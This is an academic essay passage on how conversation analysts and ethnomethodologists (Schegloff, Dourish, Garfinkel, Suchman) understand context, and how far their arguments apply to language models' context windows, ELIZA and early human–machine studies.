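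The second test, which Schegloff calls procedural consequentiality, is whether the fact makes a difference to the particular bit of talk the analyst wants to explain. Two doctors in a hospital may be talking as doctors about a medical matter and still refer to the fourth player for Wednesday's golf just as anyone else would. The fact that they are doctors passes the first test, but it doesn't explain how they refer to the golfer.

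Mondada gives an example that passes both tests. Someone phones the police and says, "I'd like to report a loud party." Schegloff wants the analyst to explain why this counts as a complaint to the authorities by starting from the caller's words, rather than from the fact that the call is to the police. People "report" something to an authority, and the same caller probably wouldn't use that word when complaining to the building's management company. The word shows that the caller is treating this as a call to the police, and it helps to make it one. Dialling the number isn't enough, since people also make joke calls to the police.

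In another of her examples, someone from a school calls a pupil's parents to say that their son "was reported absent" from two classes that day, rather than that he was missing. The word "reported" allows that the record may be wrong, and it starts an official check.

Schegloff called one consequence of his tests the paradox of proximateness. If the participants show that some outside fact matters, it becomes part of the interaction, and the analyst no longer needs to treat it as an outside fact. If they don't, it is one of countless true descriptions, and its truth doesn't justify using it.

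He also warned against assuming that more context will always change the interpretation. In the same 1992 chapter, he re-examined an utterance that Goodwin had analysed, this time as part of the whole storytelling episode. The larger sequence mattered to the details of the utterance but did not overturn Goodwin's account.

### Power, history and culture

Many scholars find these tests too strict. Several contributors to Goodwin and Duranti's volume, which also includes Schegloff's chapter, argue that a conversation depends on much that a recording doesn't show. Aaron Cicourel, a founder of ethnomethodology, insists that an analyst can't understand even a short exchange without a rich description of the background knowledge behind it. Susan Philips collected many similar events in one setting and found that small hesitations, which analysts usually explain by what is happening at that moment,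 formed part of a much larger pattern.

Lamont Lindstrom draws on the French historian Michel Foucault to examine power in debates. He looks at the rules that give some people more right than others to join a debate and decide what counts as true in it, and at how debaters manoeuvre within those rules. Goodwin and Duranti conclude that people don't create context from scratch. Even when they change it for their own purposes, they use patterns that extend far beyond the encounter.

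The dispute sharpened in 1997, when Schegloff addressed critical discourse analysis, which studies how power and domination work through language. He accused scholars who start from their own political concerns of "theoretical imperialism", arguing that they replace the participants' understanding of an event with their own.

His main example is a phone call between Tony and Marsha, who are separated or divorced. Their teenage son Joey has been staying with Marsha, and Tony wants to know when Joey left for home. He learns that someone has torn off and stolen the top of Joey's car, and that Joey is flying back. Tony asks whether Joey will go down and pick the car up later. Marsha begins to answer, but Tony is talking too, and she breaks off. She starts again with the same words and breaks off again when Tony speaks. A reader could take this as a man talking over a woman, and so as a small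 case of male power.

Schegloff goes through the call turn by turn and reaches a different conclusion. Tony's question sounded complete, so Marsha started to answer it. At almost the same moment, Tony added "well that's awful", a judgement that called for agreement. Marsha said "yeh" to the judgement and returned to the question. But people often treat a bare "yeah" as a weak response to a strong judgement, and sometimes as close to disagreement. Tony made his judgement stronger by saying that it really made him mad. Marsha then called the theft disgusting and mentioned what she had told some young people she works with about getting the top back. Once they agreed on how bad it was, she finally told Tony that Joey's friends would be driving him down.

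The evidence for this account is what Tony and Marsha do next at each point. The account explains why Marsha breaks off when she does and why Tony comes in again, while the simple story about male power explains neither. But Schegloff made up that story himself and admitted that his version wasn't sophisticated. His analysis also doesn't prove that gender had no influence on the call. A critic could still ask whether Marsha would have expected the same pressure to agree from a woman. Schegloff thinks the critic first needs an accurate account of what the two were doing.

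Schegloff added another example to show that gender can pass his tests. Four people are having dinner, and Shane asks for the butter. While he is helping himself, Nancy and Vivian each ask for some too. He jokingly says no to both of them, then adds, "Ladies last." Schegloff suggests that Shane was caught between two rules of etiquette, "first come, first served" and "ladies first", and turned the second around to excuse following the first. Passing butter doesn't require anyone to be a man or a woman. Gender matters here because Shane's remark makes it relevant. Schegloff also says that people can show they are orienting to gender without naming it.

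Mondada answers the broader charge that ethnomethodologists ignore norms, culture and history. Garfinkel thought that people use these as resources, fit them to the occasion, and keep them in existence by using them. He never said that people invent them afresh in every conversation. The methods of conversation are also general. In their 1974 paper on how people take turns, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson described a system that works regardless of who is speaking, where or about what, but that people always fit to the particular occasion. Joe, for example, could use "look" to change the subject because the word already had that use.

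This is a good reply to the claim that conversation analysts see only the present moment. It answers Lindstrom's concern less well, because power may show in what doesn't happen. Some people never call the radio station, and others have learned not to start an argument. A recording reveals the turns they didn't take only when somebody treats the silence as a missing response.

Billig also questioned the analysts' neutrality. In *Whose terms?* (1999), he disputed Schegloff's claim to study talk in the participants' own terms, and argued that conversation analysis has its own ideology, which shows in its picture of ordinary conversation as giving everybody an equal right to speak. Schegloff was talking about the distinctions people act on, not their vocabulary. Tony and Marsha wouldn't describe themselves as producing adjacency pairs, but Tony did act on the difference between "yeh" and "disgusting",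 whatever he would have called it. The point about equality is harder to dismiss, because the analysts, not the people they record, chose ordinary conversation as the starting point. Schegloff published a rejoinder the same year, under a title that contrasted discipline with self-indulgence.

The tests work best as a rule about what an analyst may claim from a particular stretch of talk. Used this way, they allow that something which fails them may still have had an effect. Schegloff himself wrote in 1992 that there may be aspects of a setting or an identity that analysts feel are relevant but can't yet show to be.

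## Does the criticism of represented context apply to a context window?

The bucket theory had a counterpart in computing. In the 1990s, researchers began putting computers into phones, rooms and everyday objects, and wanted these devices to respond to their surroundings. One name for this work was context-aware computing. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, criticised it in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), drawing mainly on ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. He was writing about devices with sensors, more than a decade before the first transformer, so his objections may not all carry over to a context window.

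### What Dourish objected to

Some of the systems Dourish discussed stored context with a piece of information, as a cue for finding it later. Others, such as an electronic tourist guide, adjusted their behaviour to the current setting. Engineers of both kinds of system had to decide what counted as context, and Dourish collected their definitions. One from 1994 covered location and the identity of nearby people and objects, and another covered location, identity, environment and time. A longer list added lighting, noise, network connections, and whether you were with your manager or a co-worker. Dey and colleagues gave the most general definition in 2001, "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of entities".

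Dourish's complaint wasn't that the lists were too short. He found four assumptions behind them and rejected each one.

| Assumption | Dourish's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| Context is information that software can encode and store. | Context is a relation: something is or isn't relevant to a particular activity. |
| Designers can define in advance what counts as context for an application. | What counts as context changes as the activity goes on. |
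| Context is stable, so the same kinds of fact matter every time the activity takes place. | Context is particular to each occasion and to the people involved. |
| Context is separate from the activity, which happens inside it. | The activity itself produces and maintains the context. |

He gives the example of two people discussing a book. The book's author is their topic, and the scorer of the winning goal in the 1953 FA Cup final is irrelevant, unless the book is about sporting trivia. We usually use "context" for things between these extremes, such as the author's coming visit to a local bookshop. But the conversation can change how much any of this matters. If one of them remarks that they are in too public a place for this discussion, their location becomes the topic. A sensor could have reported the location throughout the conversation without detecting that change.

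Dourish took his main comparison from Sacks's essay on "being ordinary". Suppose someone tells you, "I saw an accident on my way to the bank this morning." The speaker presents the accident as worth reporting and the trip to the bank as nothing special, and you go along with this if you don't ask why anyone would go to a bank. Sacks argued that events are ordinary only because people mention them as ordinary and others recognise this, and that what counts as ordinary varies between groups. Astronauts, for example, can refer in passing to Africa going by overhead. Dourish thought context works the same way, because people work out together, moment by moment, what is the activity and what is only its background.

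The designers had meant to take the sociologists seriously. Mark Weiser, who proposed embedding computers everywhere, cited the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's work on how people act in particular situations. But Dourish thought the designers had turned an argument about what context is into a demand for more data, which he called a "category error". His criticism is therefore a version of the conceptual claim that stored information is the wrong kind of thing to be context.

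The bank example also shows why the criticism may not easily apply to a context window. A location sensor would record the trip to the bank but not how the speaker treated it. Sacks's evidence, however, is in the wording of the sentence, which a language model receives as input.

### Testing the assumptions on a transformer

Engineers who work with language models still use the definition that Dourish criticised. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, build explicitly on Dey's version. Context engineering is the work of choosing and arranging the information that a model receives. They define context as

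C = ⋃ Char(e), for every e in E_rel

where Char(e) is the information that characterises an entity e, and E_rel is the set of entities "considered relevant to the interaction". If a user types "Search related documentation for me" into Google's Gemini command-line tool, these entities can include the user, the application, the terminal and any stored memory. The formula leaves open who picks E_rel, and when. If a designer picks it once, all four assumptions hold. Hua and colleagues also allow a system to adapt its context in response to feedback, which would weaken at least the assumption of stability.

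Of the four assumptions, the one about information fits a context window best. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that language-model researchers use "context" in too many senses, and defines the input context as the complete sequence of tokens available to the model at a given step. That sequence is plainly encoded information. However, a token's contribution isn't fixed, because attention weighs the token again from each later position. This makes relevance a relation, as Dourish wanted, but between vectors rather than between things people are doing.

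The assumption that designers can define context in advance is true of the window's contents but not of how the model uses them. For example, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a selective form of attention in which a small component called an indexer scores every preceding token against the current one. The model then attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, of which there are 2,048 according to *LiteTopK* (2026). With 200,000 tokens in the window, each position would use about 1 per cent of them, and the next position could use a different 1 per cent. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism.

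Nobody programmed these models to treat location or the identity of nearby people as relevant. But designers did choose the window size of 2,048, and training fixed the weights that produce the scores, so the procedure, though not its results, is settled in advance. A conversation analyst can hardly object to that alone, since the rules of turn-taking are general too.

For the same reason, relevance in a transformer isn't stable. The model can use A's question in one way when it produces "Who?" and in another after A says "I've no idea". The internal states at the earlier positions do stay the same, which is why repeating a text can help. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, for popular models, doubling the prompt beat using it once in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none. When the models reasoned before answering, repetition made little or no difference, and the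 paper notes that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request anyway.

Separating context from activity works worst of all for a context window. A tourist guide with sensors can record where the tourist is separately from what the tourist is doing, but a transformer has a single sequence for both context and activity. In the exchange about tonight's guests, the model's "Who?" is part of the conversation and then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

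*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these earlier replies can matter. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and three turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting meant for UMAP when its earlier reply was in the window, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

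The researchers also had a language model check 729 responses by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 of them, or 14.3 per cent, for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. In 39 cases, the largest category, the response stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or asked for something different. Huang and colleagues then reran the cases from the three largest categories with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and all the problems disappeared. This suggests that length alone wasn't the cause, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, since a false statement can't carry over from a history that no longer contains it.

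These findings count against treating the window as a fixed background to what the model does, and against concluding too quickly that the model does what B does. In those 39 cases, the earlier reply shaped what came next more than the user's latest instruction did. This is evidence of a recurring fault rather than a general inability, because the cases make up only about 5 per cent of the responses and the judge was a language model.

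### Who decides what enters the window?

Dourish's criticism applies more strongly one step earlier, when somebody puts the input together. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the model's earlier replies are part of its context at the next turn only because software includes them in the new input. Anthropic describes context engineering as curating "the optimal set of tokens", which leaves open who judges what is optimal.

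The rules can be simple. *Augmenting a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system for exploring geographical data that includes the last 20 interactions in every prompt and deletes the oldest one when a new one arrives. A request the user made 21 interactions ago is no longer in the prompt, even if it still matters. The designers found 20 to be enough, and worried that more might overwhelm the model. They may well have been right, but they chose the limit before any particular conversation began.

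*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) comes even closer to the old lists. It suggests a prompt that includes the conversation history, the current screen, the state of the system and data about the user. In its example, a banking app user says "raise the amount to 40". On the money-transfer screen this refers to the transfer, and on the credit card screen it refers to the card's limit. This is a sensible use of represented context, but if the user opened the transfer screen while still talking about the credit limit, the screen would point to the wrong reading. The model might still get it right from the conversation history, an advantage over a system that relies only on the screen.

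Other systems shorten the history as they go. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes software for a coding assistant that keeps a full record of the work but shortens older tool results in the model's copy, using fixed rules, as the window fills. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide at each turn whether the model should receive its own earlier replies. With the classifier, the model kept over 99 per cent of its full-history performance while using 87 per cent of the tokens. They also found that one-sentence summaries of the replies often worked as well as the full replies, or better.

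This editing can leave the user and the model with different records of the conversation. The user may still have every reply on the screen while the model has only a summary of them, and the chat may not show that anything is missing. People forget things too, but nobody edits B's memory between turns by a rule that A doesn't know about.

With speech, the selection can go wrong before there is any text. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied ChatGPT's "advanced voice mode" in *Everything Counts* and concluded that it probably detects the end of a turn from silence, although OpenAI hasn't published the exact method. If so, the software treats any speech followed by a pause as a complete turn that needs a response, even an "uh huh" that only encourages the other speaker to go on, or a remark meant for somebody else in the room. The length of a pause then determines what counts as relevant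 before the language model computes anything. They quote Mondada's view that nobody can decide the relevance of details "once and for all", which is very close to Dourish's objection to stability.

All of these faults come from particular arrangements that developers can change. Rudaz and colleagues mention research systems that continuously predict when a turn will end, and Huang and colleagues cite work on training models to manage their own context. People don't choose everything that reaches them either. B, for example, had no say in whether A would speak. So the fact that someone else fills the window isn't enough to distinguish conditioning from what people do with context.

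### Does conditioning already renew the context?

The hardest part of Dourish's criticism to answer is his claim that something becomes context only when the people in an interaction recognise it together. Suppose a model in B's position gives the word "who" a high attention weight. A can't see that number, and the model didn't produce it for A to respond to. Even if an engineer displayed the weights, A would see a measurement rather than a move in the conversation. But when B says "Who?", A can tell how B took the question and can object.

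But a model can also output "Who?", and A can answer, "No, I'm asking you." That correction becomes part of the sequence and changes the probabilities of everything that follows. A can't see the model's attention weights, but A can't see what happens in B's brain either.

On this reading, Heritage's idea that actions are context-shaped and context-renewing describes how a language model works. Each token depends on the ones before it and affects the ones after it, and the user's corrections enter the context in the same way. The conversation analysts' own method also supports this reading, since they too rely on what B says next.

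It does answer the charge that a context window is only a bucket. But in this formal sense, a system can easily renew its context. Even an n-gram model feeds its output back into its input. A thermostat switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it measures next, but we wouldn't say that the thermostat and the room had reached an understanding. Heritage was describing how people understand actions, and the formal version leaves out that understanding. A critic who says conditioning isn't enough has to explain what else is needed, without just repeating that models lack it.

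One possible answer is that people follow norms, while models reproduce patterns. Rudaz and colleagues make this distinction for turn-taking. People use the rules of conversation to work out who has the right or the duty to speak, and they hold each other to those rules. A model trained on recordings can estimate, perhaps very accurately, how likely a change of speaker is at any moment. But according to Rudaz and colleagues, it still isn't using the norms that may explain the pattern in people's turns. Similarly, B owes A a response to the question, whereas a model only makes some continuations more probable.

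The critic then has to explain how anyone could tell the difference. When a person breaks a norm, analysts look at what happens next, because the person may apologise or explain. Language models do this too. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with filler, GPT-5.2 at one point apologised for its previous answers, calling them "unrelated garbage text", although it had never written that text. A person who found someone else's nonsense under their own name in a transcript would probably deny having written it, but GPT-5.2 could identify its own replies only by the labels in the sequence. This is a reason to doubt that its apology had the same standing as a person's. The doubt may not apply to every model, because a system with a reliable record of its own outputs could check what it had written.

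Another answer is that the human user does all the interpreting. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* traces this interpretive work from divination and horoscopes to present-day language models, and describes people "making sense of interactively presented non-sense". Someone with a job interview may find that the day's horoscope fits it remarkably well, though its writer knew nothing about the interview. The comparison is useful for chatbots but limited, because a horoscope stays the same when the reader objects to it, while a model's next reply usually changes.

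The critic could also deny that a model is a party to the conversation. Dourish's paper doesn't settle this, because the parties in his account were people who used computers and gave them meaning, and he wasn't considering machines that take turns. Pointing out that a model has no body isn't enough either. Dourish's earlier essay, *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing*, defined embodiment as presence and participation in the world, and counted conversations as embodied. In 2004 he described embodiment as being available for engagement, and said that it wasn't about physical reality. His objection therefore differs from Durt's, because in Durt's view the missing context includes bodily experience and the world outside the text.

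What counts as participating therefore matters. If it depends on what a system does over several turns, such as dropping an interpretation once the user has rejected it and not returning to it later, then recordings and experiments can show how far a given model participates. The cases in which GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier reply would count against it. If participating requires something that no series of turns could reveal, the critic is asking more of a model than conversation analysts ask of B. That might be justified, but Dourish's four counter-claims don't provide the argument it needs.

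## What did early studies of people and machines find?

The idea that the human user does all the interpreting is older than language models. In the late 1950s, Garfinkel set up an experiment in which one person had to do all the interpreting, because the replies they received had nothing to do with what they said.

### The counselling experiment

Garfinkel (2019) describes the experiment in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, which he wrote for a 1959 congress in Italy and which first appeared in full sixty years later. He recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways of giving people advice. Each student described a serious personal problem, then used an intercom to ask a supposed trainee counsellor at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom so that the counsellor couldn't hear, and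 recorded comments. The counsellor was an experimenter in the next room, and Garfinkel had chosen the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers.

None of the students had trouble getting through the session. One of them, who was Jewish, asked whether he should continue dating a girl who wasn't. The answer was no, and he wondered whether an outsider could see things he couldn't. Two questions later, he asked whether he should still date her if his father agreed but didn't seem to mean it. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he supposed the counsellor didn't know what his father was like. When he asked whether the couple could raise their children in a neutral religion, he got another yes and started thinking about a religion the two of them might almost make up themselves. He said afterwards that the answers had a lot of meaning for him.

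Another student was struggling with his physics degree. By the end he had gathered that he should quit university, and he reflected that he wanted to be an inventor and didn't really need a degree for that.

Garfinkel printed both sessions, and the first nine answers are the same in each: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. One student heard them as advice about a girlfriend and the other as advice about physics.

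Garfinkel called what the students were doing the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat what they see or hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, and use what they know about the pattern to interpret the evidence. Suppose a student asks, "Should I tell Priya that Sam is coming tonight?" and the answer is "No." The student has already mentioned that Priya and Sam have quarrelled, so the student concludes that the counsellor expects Priya to stay away if she finds out. The student treats the "no" as evidence of what the counsellor thinks, and uses that supposed view to interpret the "no" as advice about getting Priya to come. If a later answer doesn't fit, the student can decide that the counsellor had something else in mind and reinterpret the first "no".

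The students did this all the time. If an answer was unclear, they waited for later ones to explain it. If two answers contradicted each other, they decided that the counsellor had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had asked the question badly. The student with the girlfriend asked whether he should tell his future children about the religious difference or let them believe there had never been one. The counsellor said "no", which doesn't answer that question, but the student took it to mean that he should tell them, and more or less agreed.

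The students also credited the counsellor with ideas from their own questions. The physics student asked whether he should come to the university every evening to study, heard "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. All the students were surprised by how much of the advice had come from them.

Some students suspected a trick, but they were reluctant to act on the suspicion, and it faded when the answers made sense. Even suspicious students usually found meaning in the answers, which they took as evidence of deceit. The students found it very hard to accept that an answer had no connection with their question.

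In the exchange about tonight's guests, when B misunderstood the question, A's next turn showed that something was wrong. But the counsellor's next answer could reveal a misunderstanding only by accident, so the students could keep building an interpretation without anyone correcting it. They produced a context for the answers that the counsellor didn't share.

Garfinkel called the experiment a demonstration and said he had designed it to exaggerate the documentary method. He studied only ten students, and he reported most of his findings without saying how many students each one applied to. The students also had a good reason to look for advice in the answers, because he had told them they would get some. The experiment shows how much people can contribute when the other side contributes nothing relevant, but not how much they contribute when the other side responds to them.

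### ELIZA and LYRIC

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote ELIZA, which many people consider the first chatbot. Garfinkel worked with it at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and with a similar program called LYRIC at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969. He never published this work, but *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs it from printouts, notes and recordings in his archive.

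ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and followed a script to turn them into a reply. In the best-known script, DOCTOR, it played a psychotherapist who mostly asks questions to get patients talking. If the user mentioned a mother or father, for example, ELIZA asked about the user's family. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on."

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist is free to seem to know almost nothing. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", you assume there is a reason for the question. Garfinkel had found his students reasoning the same way.

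Weizenbaum was surprised that some of his office staff wanted time alone with ELIZA although they knew it was a program. He later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to Eisenmann and colleagues, he had built ELIZA to show how superficial conversation with a machine was. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret each other, which would mean he began with a question much like Garfinkel's.

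Garfinkel saw ELIZA as a useful research tool. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, written with Sacks as co-investigator, he pointed out that an analyst could know exactly which rules produced the machine's side of the conversation. Anything those rules didn't explain had to come from the user. In a recorded discussion in 1968, he said ELIZA supplied only "one half", and that you couldn't understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist".

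Eisenmann and colleagues explain the user's half with Trust Conditions, their name for an idea that Garfinkel published in 1963. People who do something together assume that everyone is following the same rules, and that the others assume this too. They also treat each other as competent until someone shows otherwise. They apply the rules flexibly, letting some unclear things pass in the hope that they will make sense later and accepting that no rule spells out every case.

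On this account, ELIZA's users treated its replies as responses to what they had just typed because people ordinarily treat replies that way. They could continue unless the program made it obvious that it wasn't following the same rules. If several attempts to sort out a problem failed, they might stop treating the program as a competent partner.

Eisenmann and colleagues also suggest that users found these conversations satisfying because they put so much work into them. They say that participants in Garfinkel's yes-or-no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers than with considered ones. The counselling experiment can't support that comparison, since nobody in it received considered answers.

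In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman treats the counselling experiment as support for Weizenbaum's view that the apparent intelligence came from the users. Eisenmann and colleagues present Garfinkel as disagreeing with Weizenbaum. These readings can both be right, because Garfinkel agreed with Weizenbaum about where the apparent intelligence came from but not that users were making a mistake about the machine. Garfinkel was more interested in how users produced a meaningful conversation, and he regarded its meaning as real because they had achieved it by the same methods people use with each other.

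He had made a similar argument in 1964, while debating witches with the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman said that witches obviously aren't real and that sociologists should help correct the belief that they are. Garfinkel and Sacks replied that a sociologist's job is to explain how people's practices make witches real for them.

Garfinkel's position explains how people could find a conversation with ELIZA meaningful without being foolish. But anyone who thought the program sympathised with them was still wrong, even though ordinary reasoning had led them to that belief.

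Some users also seem to have knowingly worked around ELIZA's limits. A post on Grand Text Auto (2008) quotes Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers. She found that some users tried to expose ELIZA as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. Turkle thought they wanted to maintain the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them. This fits Garfinkel's view that the program depended on its users, but because these people knew what would confuse ELIZA, it is hard to describe them as deluded or as simply assuming that it was competent.

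### Scripts that were meant to fail

Garfinkel had often disrupted everyday situations to find out what people take for granted in them. He and his student William Korn did the same with LYRIC, a program for teaching physics and mathematics, by using it for conversation and trying to make the exchanges break down. The archive contains fifteen of their runs.

In one run, Garfinkel mostly hesitated. He typed "Uh" and some dots, and the program replied "PLEASE ELABORATE." He typed "Well" and more dots, and it replied "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." He typed that he was still thinking about what to say, and it replied with a question about what he thought about it. Eventually it printed that its opinion wasn't important, and then "MACHINE DOWN".

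A person would probably have realized that Garfinkel was about to say something, and waited. LYRIC treated everything he entered as a finished turn, much as ChatGPT's voice mode seems to treat any speech followed by a pause.

Korn also rewrote the scripts. One version answered "Your what?" whenever the user's sentence contained "my", so somebody who typed "I'm having problems with my mother" would get a ridiculous reply. Two other versions gave randomly chosen replies, like Garfinkel's counsellor.

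Eisenmann and colleagues argue that such breakdowns reveal what people expect of a conversation. That is plausible, but the evidence from LYRIC is weak. Garfinkel was making the trouble himself, so the run with the pauses doesn't show how an unsuspecting user would have reacted. "MACHINE DOWN" probably means that the program crashed or shut down, which is better evidence about the program than about how people make sense of things. Garfinkel left only hints about his aims, and the runs apparently stopped when he didn't get funding for more.

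One of those hints, a note at the end of a printout, contrasts "docile texts" with a text that someone goes through for the first time, line by line. The person at the keyboard had to decide what each reply meant without knowing what would come next, while anyone who reads the finished printout can see where the conversation went. Eisenmann and colleagues think that critics who called users deluded were judging them by the finished text and overlooking the work that produced it.

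This contrast separates people from language models less neatly than it might seem to. A model may receive a whole chat history at once, but the causal mask keeps later text from affecting its internal states at earlier positions.

Philip Agre, an AI researcher who worked with Garfinkel in the 1980s and 1990s, applied Garfinkel's ideas to the design of computer systems. In *Representation and indexicality*, a chapter from his 1997 book, Agre (2009) asks how an agent's actions and words come to be about particular things in the world, such as a cup or a broken refrigerator.

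In a passage that Eisenmann and colleagues quote, he says people may disagree about exactly what words like "there" or "then" refer to, and nobody will remark on it unless it causes trouble. For example, when A asks who is coming "tonight", A may mean dinner, while B includes people dropping in for a drink at eleven. They can have the whole conversation without noticing the difference.

Agre criticised formal theories that explain such words by describing a situation and the things in it that the words could refer to. He thought such a theory could explain what "tonight" might refer to, but not how A and B picked out one particular evening. To explain that, researchers have to study what people do. They would then see indexicality as "an active phenomenon of context construction", rather than only as the dependence of words on a context that is already there. Seven years later, Dourish made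 a similar argument about devices with sensors.

### Suchman's photocopier

Suchman studied people using a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Her 1987 book about the study was based on her 1984 Berkeley dissertation, according to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013). Xerox also issued a version as a report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985).

The study began with complaints that one of the company's copiers was too complicated. This puzzled its designers, who thought even the most complex copier was fairly simple. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching new users work from written instructions. They were visibly confused, and so was she, which convinced her that she needed video recordings to understand what was going wrong.

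Xerox researchers then tried to build a more helpful machine. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983) presented one design, which drew on an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and her colleague Austin Henderson. Users would only need to describe their originals and the copies they wanted, without having to understand the copier.

Suchman filmed people as they used a help system of this kind for the first time. They worked in pairs, so they talked to each other about what they were doing. They first answered questions on the computer about the originals and the copies. The computer used their answers to choose a plan for the job, then showed the instructions one screen at a time. The instructions on each screen ended with an action that the machine could detect, and doing it brought up the next screen.

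The designers assumed that people who followed the instructions were also following the plan, so the software could use the plan as the context for interpreting whatever they did. This is an almost pure case of represented context, since the computer had a description of the situation and fitted each action into it.

Suchman thought plans were more like maps. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can look around. Similarly, an instruction can be short because the people following it can look at the machine and work out which part it refers to. The help system relied on users to do this, but couldn't detect how they did it.

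The machine could detect only documents in the trays, covers opening and closing, and the choices users made on the screen. It had no access to what they read, looked at, or said to each other.

Suchman organised her transcripts around this difference, using four columns. The first records what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, and the second records what they did that it could. The third records what the users could see or hear the machine do, and the fourth gives the designers' reasons for making it do that. Readers can see how little of the users' reasoning, in the first column, reached the machine, and how little of the designers' reasoning, in the fourth, reached the users.

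An invented case, based on Suchman's description of the system, shows how a breakdown could develop. A screen tells two users to put a page face down on the glass and close the cover. They misread the instruction, put the page face up and close the cover. The machine detects the closed cover, and the software treats it as a sign that the page is in place. It then shows the next screen, which tells them to press a button to start copying. Suchman points out that a new screen implies that everything the previous one asked for is done, so the users have reason to think they put the page in correctly. They press the button and get a blank sheet. Because the system seems to have approved every earlier step, they look for the problem in the wrong place.

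Suchman calls this a "garden path". People do the same thing to each other when they don't notice a misunderstanding until later, when it may be hard to tell where it started. But they can also catch one early. In one conversation she cites, a doctor asks a patient whether she has ever had palpitations, and she says no, her feet don't hurt but they sometimes swell. The doctor can tell from this that she hasn't understood the word, and explains it. The patient didn't know anything was wrong, and if she had only said "no", the doctor might not have noticed either.

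Like a bare "no", the closed cover in the copier example fits the correct understanding and the mistaken one equally well. The users' conversation might have shown which understanding they had, but the machine had no access to it.

More sensors would have helped in this case, and the system was fairly flexible within the limits of what it could detect. Before showing an instruction, it worked backwards from the last step of the procedure to find the first unmet condition. When users copied a second page, it skipped any instructions whose conditions still held from the first. Suchman notes that it could do this without any information that this was a second page.

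Suchman describes a study by Burke (1982) in which instructors taught people to assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructor and the learner could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors who couldn't get a response tended to describe everything in too much detail, apparently to prevent problems they couldn't fix later. Instructors who were there in person said very little at first, then watched what the learner did and added more if necessary.

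### How much of this applies to language models?

In all three studies, people produced most of the context that made the exchanges meaningful. The researchers could say this with some confidence because they knew how little the replies depended on what people said or did. The counsellor's answers didn't depend on the questions at all, ELIZA's replies depended on keywords, and the copier's screens depended on a handful of actions.

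A language model's replies can depend on every word in its context window. The counsellor's nine answers worked equally well for a question about a girlfriend and one about a physics degree, but if we swapped a current chatbot's replies to those two students, both would notice immediately. So we can't assume that a chatbot's users supply all the meaning just because Garfinkel's students did. We also can't isolate what the users contribute by subtracting the program's rules, as Garfinkel hoped to do with ELIZA, because nobody can yet state the rules by which a large model produces its replies.

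The counselling experiment is still a reason to be careful with what users report. Garfinkel's students said they had received sensible advice, and some thought the counsellor understood them. If users say the same about a chatbot, that alone doesn't show that it understood them. A better test would include some replies unrelated to the user's question, to see whether people rate them differently.

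Suchman's columns would also look different if the machine were a language model. The copier had no access to much of what her users said to each other, but a voice assistant could receive it as text. If one of them said "I think it goes face up", the model could use that remark to correct the mistake. But if the two worked in silence and then typed "done", the model would have no more information about the page than the copier had after the cover closed. Unlike the copier, though, it could ask which way up the page was.

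## What do recordings of people with language models show?

Unlike Suchman's copier, chatbots and voice assistants can use much of what people type or say. Chat logs and video recordings show how people make use of this ability, though conversation analysts have only recently begun to study them. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) cites a review by Mlynář and colleagues of more than fifty studies of people with AI systems. Forty of the studies were about robots or voice interfaces, and only two were about typed chatbots, neither of which ran on a language model.

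The studies of language models follow a few conversations turn by turn. They can show what people do when something goes wrong, but not how often that happens or how capable a model is. Several also used models that companies have since replaced.

### Who corrects a misunderstanding?

Pütz and Esposito wrote their own test conversations, instead of recording ordinary users, to show that ChatGPT relies on people for repair. They tested the GPT-3.5 version and could change one message while keeping the rest the same.

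In one test, the user wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," where "it" could mean either object. ChatGPT assumed the violin had broken and said it was sorry to hear that. Pütz and Esposito then tried several different replies from the user. In one, the user didn't object but mentioned being left with small pieces of glass. ChatGPT switched to the bottle and gave advice about broken glass, without acknowledging that it had just been talking about a violin. In another, the user said that the bottle had broken, not the violin, and ChatGPT apologised and retold the accident correctly. In a third, the user said that "the other thing" had broken and mentioned glass. ChatGPT apologised but described someone dropping a bottle, when the user had dropped a violin on one.

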